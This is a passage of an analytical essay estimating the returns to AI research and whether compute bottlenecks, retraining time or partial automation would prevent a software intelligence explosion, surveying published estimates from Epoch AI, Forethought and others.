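Ho and Whitfill set w equal to compute's share of research spending. The justification is that a company in a competitive market keeps buying each input until another dollar brings the same benefit whichever input it goes to. The share of spending then equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input rises by one per cent. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes the share 59 per cent. Restricting salaries to research staff, adding the shares that employees receive, and using a broader definition of research costs raises it to about 75 per cent. They took 67 per cent as a compromise. OpenAI's compute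 spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 log points, so

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

The exact share hardly matters, since 59 per cent would give 1.12 and 75 per cent would give 1.19. Including compute at all matters much more, because it raises the growth of effort by about a third compared with counting staff alone, and so lowers r by about a quarter.

Even 1.15 may be too low, because it is based on compute measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more computation each year. If computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, the rate used in the inference estimates, experiment compute grows by nearly 1.6 log points and the combined measure by about 1.33.

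### A worked grid

The table shows three rates of software growth, each divided by three measures of effort. The 1.5-fold annual rate is a pessimistic reading of the evidence on pretraining, 3-fold is a little above the central estimate, and 10-fold is Ho's broad estimate for finished models.

| Software growth per year | Log points | Leading companies' staff (0.86) | Staff and experiment compute (1.15) | Staff across the AI sector (0.21) |
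|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11 |

For r to equal 1, efficiency has to grow about 2.4-fold a year if effort is measured by staff alone, and 3.2-fold if compute counts as well. The central estimate for pretraining, 2.7-fold, is between the two, so r is about 1.15 on the first measure and 0.86 on the second. Two analysts could therefore accept the same evidence on software but disagree about whether progress would accelerate, because they chose different but defensible measures of effort.

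Neither of the company measures is clearly better. If experiments drove part of past progress, leaving them out attributes gains from extra compute to researchers, which makes r too high. But both measures leave out universities and smaller firms, where effort has probably grown more slowly, and this makes r too low. The sector-wide column overstates r because it counts a newcomer at a small company the same as a researcher with access to a leading company's chips. An r of 11 would mean that doubling the field's effort improves software about two-thousandfold, which is hard to believe.

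*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the staff measure and averages four published rates of software growth. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of inference (1.17 log points). The other half is split equally among the central pretraining estimate (0.99), image classifiers (0.92) and the part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale (0.09). The average is 0.92, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Dropping the scale-independent estimate would raise r to about 1.26, even though it has one sixth of the weight. The staff data begin in late 2022, while the inference data cover 2024 and 2025, and the other three rates cover roughly the decade from 2012. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, but no one has good data for both the numerator and the denominator over the same period.

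### Fitting the equation to a time series

A series with many observations lets researchers drop the assumption of steady growth. Erdil and colleagues start from the exact solution of the law of motion between two dates, t₁ and t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β δ ∫ R^λ dt

The integral adds up the research done between the dates, after the exponent λ has adjusted each moment's effort for duplication. Each pair of dates gives one equation, and there are three unknowns (λ, β and δ), so estimating them requires at least four observations of software efficiency. Progress is also irregular, so the researchers add a random component that allows for small fluctuations and occasional large jumps, which requires still more data.

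They compare three ways of estimating the unknowns. Linear regression uses the logarithmic form of the equation to explain the growth rate by the levels of efficiency and effort. It is simple but breaks down if efficiency ever stalls or falls, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that would make the observed series most probable. It can handle reversals and jumps, but needs plenty of data and a realistic description of the randomness. A Bayesian estimate begins with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist. It can therefore work with a single observation, though one observation isn't enough to test whether the equation is wrong.

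Computer chess offers the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each new version gains in playing strength on the Elo scale. By the developers' figures, doubling compute adds about 99 Elo points, so Erdil and colleagues could convert the ratings into 255 observations of software efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes, which gives no direct information about the people involved.

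Maximum likelihood gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. This estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out acceleration. For the same program, the ratio method would give an r of about 2.4, because efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing grew 23 per cent.

The fitted values help explain the difference. If r is 0.83, testing that grows 23 per cent a year can sustain software growth of only about 19 per cent a year, far below the 55 per cent that Stockfish achieved. By the formula above, such a gap would take nearly eight years to halve once it was small, so growth may have stayed above its steady rate for most of the period. Part of the gap probably also comes from a jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Dividing average growth rates treats that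 jump as ordinary progress spread over the decade, whereas the fitted model allows for rare jumps.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether their measure of effort had a detectable influence on progress, a test that any serious measure should pass but many don't. The chess measure passed with a p-value of about 0.004, meaning that data like these would be unlikely if testing had no effect. But when the researchers fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the series and used it to predict the rest, including effort improved the predictions only slightly. Causation could also run in the other direction, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. To rule that out, the researchers needed something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, and they found nothing suitable.

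### Why the two exponents are hard to separate

When software and effort both grow at constant rates, the data determine λ/β but not λ or β individually. The logarithms of A and R are then straight lines over time, and every pair of exponents with the right ratio fits them equally well. For instance, λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25 and λ = 1.2 with β = 1 both give r = 1.2. The exponents can be separated only if effort departs from its trend, for example through a hiring freeze or a sudden influx of researchers, which shows how progress responds. Stockfish's testing was irregular enough to separate them.

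λ and β are very hard to estimate separately from data on the American economy. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom and colleagues' annual data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series had a correlation of 0.974, so for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Their estimate of the ratio λ/β was much more precise, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but that precision depends on assuming that λ is positive. The data gave little support to that assumption, since they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

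The same weakness affects forecasts for AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of how chance would affect the timing of an intelligence explosion, borrows λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and says they are only illustrative. With λ = 1.40, doubling research effort would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6, whereas economists usually expect λ to be below 1.

The choice matters a lot even if r does not change. With the borrowed values, r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39, the value Chan and colleagues use, so a tenfold speed-up requires an efficiency gain of less than 400-fold. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, the required gain is about a millionfold. Smooth historical data can't distinguish these cases.

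### Four fields with sparse data

Erdil and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to four fields where they had only an average rate of software progress and a count of authors. Two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are part of AI. The other two are SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints.

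| Field | Software doubling time | Simple ratio | Bayesian median of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. Before seeing any data, the researchers allowed r to be almost anything, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37. Using a single average rate narrowed that interval a lot. But they also chose starting assumptions that made steady growth the typical outcome, and the simple ratio is correct when growth is steady. The medians being close to the ratios is therefore only weak evidence for either.

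The value of r depends on how fast research inputs grew as well as how fast software improved. Image classifiers improved more than twice as fast as SAT solvers, yet their r is less than half as large. The ratios imply that the number of authors grew almost 90 per cent a year in computer vision and less than 9 per cent a year in SAT solving. The data for SAT solvers are also weak, because the two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time for chips with a report that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

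Epoch AI points out that the vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. The feedback loop depends on inference efficiency, so the threshold of r = 1 doesn't apply exactly to either field.

Researchers also disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it more closely resembles modern AI research. Relying on chess puts r a little below 1, while relying on image recognition puts it a little above. The largest single gain in the chess engine Stockfish came from neural networks, which were developed outside the project, so the count of tests leaves out the work of developing them. It is hard to know how often work on language models benefits from outside ideas in this way.

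### Adding what efficiency misses

Forethought starts from the same estimates and adds a calculation for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improvement on problems with large amounts of data was 28 per cent a year. Between 1970 and 2014, American programming jobs grew about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, which suggests that effort grew around 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought has little confidence in this figure, since the number of people with programming jobs is a poor measure of how many improve algorithms.

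It then makes two upward adjustments. The first is for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning, better tools around the model, and methods that make it generate text faster. If training efficiency doubles in a year and these methods produce a second doubling, the same research effort has brought two doublings instead of one. Forethought thinks this could raise r by up to a factor of two. The second is for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, and could plausibly raise r by another factor of two. After both adjustments, Forethought's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

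The adjustments make sense, but their size is a matter of judgement. Estimates of software progress in finished models offer a partial check, because they include work after pretraining and at least some new capabilities. They range from about 3.6-fold to 10-fold a year, which in log points is 1.3 to 2.3 times the pretraining rate. Applying both doublings in full would imply that software improves more than 50-fold a year. So the evidence supports roughly one of the two doublings, unless new capabilities are worth far more than benchmarks indicate. The adjustment also assumes that the measure of effort covers the people who work on post-training. If that group grew faster than other groups of researchers, part of the increase in r would disappear.

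Forethought lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2 when it assumes the stock of chips stays fixed. One reason is that researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from. Another is that growing compute has repeatedly let researchers find the easy algorithmic improvements at scales nobody had explored, while with fixed chips they would have to keep searching at the same scale.

For comparison, Tom Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Forethought says both may be too high. Chips have clearly improved very quickly for a long time, so an r of a few for software would not be unprecedented. The American economy has a much lower r of about 0.3.

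All these estimates treat r as constant over the period. Forethought supports this assumption partly by pointing to industries in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as they have for transistors and solar panels over several decades. This evidence is indirect, since making more of a product is different from doing research on it.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the Bayesian method to language models, using the number of published papers on the subject as the measure of effort. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Taken alone, the figure for language models is some of the strongest evidence that r exceeds 1.

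They also calculated r using the weighted mix of staff and compute at OpenAI as the input. Software grew by 1.1 log points a year and this input by 1.15, which gives an r of 0.96. Their two estimates for language models differ by a factor of two, mainly because the number of papers grew more slowly than the resources of a leading company. Stopping the growth of compute would lower the effective return further, by an amount that depends on how well researchers can do without experiments.

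Ho and Whitfill consider both measures flawed. Counting papers on language is a poor proxy because it doesn't record the training of models, which is much of the work. It also omits research in neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Company data leave out the academic research that companies build on. Adding academia would probably slow the measured growth of effort and raise r, since universities have been acquiring compute and staff more slowly than companies. But some academic ideas may be of little use to a leading company, because nobody has shown that they work at its scale.

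The output data are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, in which case a single rate for the whole period is misleading.

The table below collects the published estimates. It includes one by Davidson and Houlden, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports it.

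| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program, daily tests | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95 per cent) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90 per cent) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90 per cent) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90 per cent) |
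| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90 per cent) |
| Forethought | Several fields, with upward adjustments | none | about 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | The same, with fixed hardware | none | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90 per cent) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90 per cent) |
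| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Average of four rates, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95 per cent) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not all independent, so counting them would exaggerate the evidence. Several depend on the same finding that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every nine months, and Forethought's ranges start from Erdil and colleagues' results. The intervals are also too narrow to reflect the overall uncertainty, because each is conditional on one measure of effort. For language models, changing the measure moved r from 1.89 to 0.96, which is outside the first estimate's interval.

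### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill's deeper objection is to the equation itself, so better statistics would not remove it. Jones designed the equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Automated research could increase effort by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and no historical data cover such rapid growth. The equation also places no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough of them could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested a version in which the current level of software limits what extra effort can achieve at one time. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

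Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of historical data. They suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better training data by training models while controlling the data and the algorithms separately. If most progress came from data, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. It would still be possible, since AI systems can filter and check data and write new problems to practise on.

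Another proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. In historical data, companies with more compute also have more staff and perhaps better ideas, so nobody can tell which of these caused the progress. Random assignment would remove that problem and show how much a researcher's output falls when compute is scarce, and so how much weight compute should have in the measure of effort.

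They also want to know whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they do, researchers could learn most of what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers tested this, but only with small models. Testing an algorithm at the scale of a leading model takes as much compute as training one, which only a few companies could afford.

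## Whether scarce compute for experiments stops the loop

AI researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work just by thinking about it, so they train models with it and measure the results. These experiments need chips. In software-centric models of takeoff, the stock of chips is fixed, so a company that suddenly gains a million automated researchers gains no extra chips to test their ideas. It may have fewer chips for experiments than before, because the automated researchers run on chips too. The loop could therefore stall even if r was well above 1 in the past, when compute for experiments was growing along with staff.

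### How companies divide their research compute

Leading companies spend most of their research compute on things other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about 10 per cent going to final training runs. The other 90 per cent paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released. The total comes from press reports of investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which makes $2 billion for 2024. It then combined the two categories because it didn't know how OpenAI had distinguished them.

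Newer figures from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, for example when a job fails.

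The proportions may have changed since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share must have started below 1 per cent, but running AI workers now takes chips that could be used for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, predicts that a leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI researchers.

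A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't free much compute for experiments by cancelling final training runs. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, cancelling every final run would have increased the compute for other research by about 11 per cent.

### Abundant labour and fixed compute

Economists usually describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and both equal 1 at the start, research effort is

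R = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ measures how much compute matters at the starting point. When σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes R = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5), compute stays at 1, and automation multiplies labour by 100:

- σ = 0.5: R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2
- σ = 1: R = 100^0.5 = 10
- σ = 2: R = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

Progress speeds up by less than this because some work is duplicated. With λ = 0.6, progress is about 1.5, 4 and 8 times as fast in the three cases.

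These figures show the initial jump. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much more effort the next increase in labour brings. Let s be the percentage by which R rises when labour rises by one per cent. If labour is proportional to A and experiments are fixed, a one per cent gain in software changes the growth rate by λs − β per cent, so growth speeds up only if r is greater than 1/s. The table gives this threshold for r when labour has grown 100-fold, again with equal weights.

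| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling on effort | r needed for acceleration at 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none | 1.1 |

When σ is below 1, s falls towards zero as labour grows, so no value of r can sustain the acceleration. Acceleration could continue only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a constant human workforce could also have produced an explosion, which is hard to believe. When σ is above 1, s approaches 1 and the threshold is again r = 1.

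At σ = 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With equal weights the threshold is 2, so fixed compute has the same effect as halving r. Forethought also halved its range for r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, but did so by judgement rather than with this formula. With the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill chose for OpenAI, the threshold is 3, which is higher than any published central estimate of r for a field of AI.

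### Borrowing σ from other industries

Economists have mostly estimated σ for labour and physical capital, such as machinery. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights would limit the increase in research effort to about fivefold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a range across such studies equivalent to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit the increase to somewhere between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

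Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The studies typically cover data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input that has become plentiful, which automated researchers might do in days. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a factory probably wouldn't gain as much from smarter workers.

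Forethought also considers it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and it is sceptical even of a 30-fold limit. Its preferred range is equivalent to σ between 0.83 and 1. The two ends of this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so Forethought concludes that scarce compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages.

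That comparison makes the bottleneck look milder than it is. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 6-fold at one end of the range and 10-fold at the other. The difference is modest, but even σ = 1 imposes a large penalty. If experiments don't come to need less compute, acceleration at 100 times the labour requires an r between 2 and 3.5 across the range. Forethought's range is therefore compatible with a large early jump in the pace of research, but doesn't guarantee that the pace would keep rising.

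### One dataset, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. Its data cover OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on the way companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If the two inputs replace each other easily, it will shift a lot. The production function implies

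ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a regression line is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu allowed the constant to differ between companies and found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This makes compute and labour easy substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion is possible if r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. Developers of larger models may need larger experiments, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its best models. They represented this number by K/T, where T is the compute used in training. When they added T to the regression, they estimated σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,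 extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier-scale experiments also grows, so the loop stalls if the stock of chips is fixed.

An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a company increases its compute per researcher sixfold. A twofold change in relative prices has changed the mix of inputs sixfold, so σ is ln 6/ln 2, or about 2.6. Now suppose that training runs have also become ten times as large. A frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher, so σ is ln 0.6/ln 0.2, or about 0.3. In both calculations the company spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. The extra spending suggests that compute can easily replace labour if compute has become cheaper, but that the company can't do without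 the relevant experiments if they have become more expensive.

The data can't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if total compute were the correct input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. It changed the estimate drastically, which counts against the first result. But they had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on press reports of that ratio at OpenAI in 2024. The second regression therefore uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute. This helps explain its nearly perfect fit and means that its estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount varied with relative prices.

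The one-third ratio comes from the same two budget figures that Epoch AI pooled. If final runs took only a tenth of the total, most of what OpenAI called training didn't go to training released models. If the true ratio was constant over time, using the wrong value wouldn't bias σ, since it would only change the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because their assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

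The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but the first was less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduced it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89, below the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow effort to rise several hundredfold before it reached the ceiling. The standard errors may also be too small, because they are clustered by company and there are only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

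### Cheaper experiments and the moving frontier

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the report behind Forethought's estimates of r, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If improved algorithms let a researcher train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can test ideas on such models. The number of experiments is then proportional to AK instead of K, even though the chips haven't changed. Labour is also proportional to A, so both inputs grow together. Doubling both doubles R whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for acceleration is again r = 1.

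This reply assumes that the useful size of an experiment stays the same, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might not. Researchers who had a hypothetical GPT-12 might learn little from experiments on models like GPT-3 and might need something like GPT-10. Better algorithms make final runs and experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so they don't change the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run. In this case σ matters again, and a value near zero stops the loop.

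In an intermediate case, the effective compute needed for a useful experiment might rise as the square root of A. The number of experiments that fixed chips can run would then also rise as the square root of A. If σ is below 1, effort eventually grows no faster than the number of experiments, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how quickly the compute needed for a useful experiment grows as models improve, which none of these studies measures.

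Forethought argues from history that frontier-scale experiments can't be essential. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which σ is zero and only experiments close to the frontier count. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because measured software progress includes innovations whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. It also doesn't show how the number of near-frontier experiments changed inside the leading companies, whose compute was growing.

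### Learning more from each experiment

Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate the results. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If experiments were a thousandth of the size, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind affects neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. It raises research effort once. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale.

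Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is also easier than deciding which of several new designs will be best at a scale nobody has tried. Small tests can miss innovations whose benefits depend on scale, so researchers eventually have to test the most promising methods at full scale. They might need only a few such tests, though, if small experiments ruled out nearly all the bad ideas first.

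Automated researchers could also choose and run experiments better. Eth and Davidson suggest that they would find bugs before using any compute, watch every run, stop it as soon as the important result was in, and analyse each result in the light of all the others. Improvements like these can be large, but they have a limit. If faulty experiments waste half of a company's compute, eliminating all of them at most doubles the number of useful experiments. In Forethought's account, a sceptic would similarly answer that ideas still become harder to find once researchers have optimised their experiments, so each advance takes more experiments and progress slows.

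Researchers could also work on methods that need few large experiments. Eth and Davidson mention prompting, fine-tuning and the tools built around a finished model. Forethought adds that the production function describes a chain limited by its weakest link, whereas there may be several routes to better AI and researchers need only one that works. This is a reasonable objection to applying a single σ to all AI research. But a route that avoids large experiments can sustain a long acceleration only if it has enough room for improvement. Fine-tuning has also been taking longer and becoming more important, as Eth and Davidson note, so it may not continue to need so little compute.

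Given these replies, a large initial speed-up is more likely than sustained acceleration. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The range is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a fitted model.

Better evidence on σ may be hard to obtain cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help to estimate the weights but provide little evidence about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1, and 46 per cent if it is 2. Managers couldn't reliably tell these apart. A tenfold increase would make the differences clearer, raising effort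 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold respectively. Companies could produce such an increase by assigning AI labour to some teams and not others, which Cunningham and colleagues propose as a cheaper substitute for varying the number of human researchers.

### Waiting for training runs

Researchers may have to train a new model before a better algorithm improves the AI systems doing the research. If each generation needed a training run of several months, as leading models do now, the loop could repeat only a few times a year, however much software improved.

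Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can make the next run a third as long and still increase effective training compute tenfold. If each run takes the same fraction k of the previous run's time, the total time for any number of runs can't exceed the length of the first divided by 1 − k. With a first run of two months, the limit is 20 months if k = 0.9 and 8 months if k = 0.75.

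Shortening training runs delays acceleration, because efficiency gains used for speed don't make the next model more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates very roughly that, without retraining, software would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double. In the law of motion, λ − β would then be 0.2. Halving the training time takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the number rises from five to six and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The proportional delay is greater in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

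A simulation in the same note gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over research and divides compute equally between finding better algorithms and continuously retraining the model. The table shows how many months the simulation takes to reach infinite software, which stands in for the real limit, whatever that is. The lower rows also assume faster initial progress.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasted 30 days | First run lasted 100 days |
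|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The simulation gives a larger delay because it assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20 per cent estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research gradually sped up. If runs take about three months at the start, Forethought thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months. Improvements that don't require retraining, such as more efficient inference, could make the explosion faster.

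Retraining therefore delays acceleration but doesn't prevent it, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if developers can't spread training efficiently across many chips. Eth and Davidson also accept that shortening every run might use up so much of the efficiency gain that r falls to 1 or below. The two bottlenecks could also reinforce each other. If researchers have to test new methods at frontier scale, each test takes about as long as a training run, so they would wait months for the result and then months more for a model that uses the new method.

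## When AI can do only part of the research

The threshold r = 1 applies once AI does all the research, which is the case Forethought examined. Before then, people still do some of the work, and AI researchers may have to wait for them. The threshold also depends on adding all research effort into one number, R, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the total counted, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than he does.

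The same problem arises with AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. In simplified notation, the share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = b e^(−H−M) + (1 − b) e^(−H)

where b is the share within the robot's reach, and H and M are the amounts of searching that people and robots have done, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. With b = 0.6, robots alone always leave at least 40 per cent of the apples, no matter how many robots there are. People alone eventually pick everything. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a week to a month of skilled human work would. But running the agent twice wouldn't double the gain. The next burst of progress would have to wait for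 a taller robot, meaning a more capable model.

Cunningham and Shetty cite a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Through 77 successive records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new training procedure invented by people, reduced it by 21 per cent, while two changes from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because people had found many of the big savings before the AI systems joined in. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that robots are plentiful, so their model leaves out the compute needed to run them.

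### Human tasks as weak links

Economists call a task that holds up all the others a weak link. In research, for example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Charles Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). How much weak links matter depends on σ, which here measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if σ is below 1 and output is unlimited on every task except one, total output is no higher than the output of that one task.

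Weak links also reduce the benefit of improving AI at tasks it already does. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), if AI accounts for 40 per cent of research spending, making AI 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by 0.4 per cent. As AI gets better at the same tasks, its share of spending falls, because more of the budget goes to the human work that now limits progress. Each further improvement therefore helps less, unless AI also takes over new tasks.

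The history of mechanisation fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

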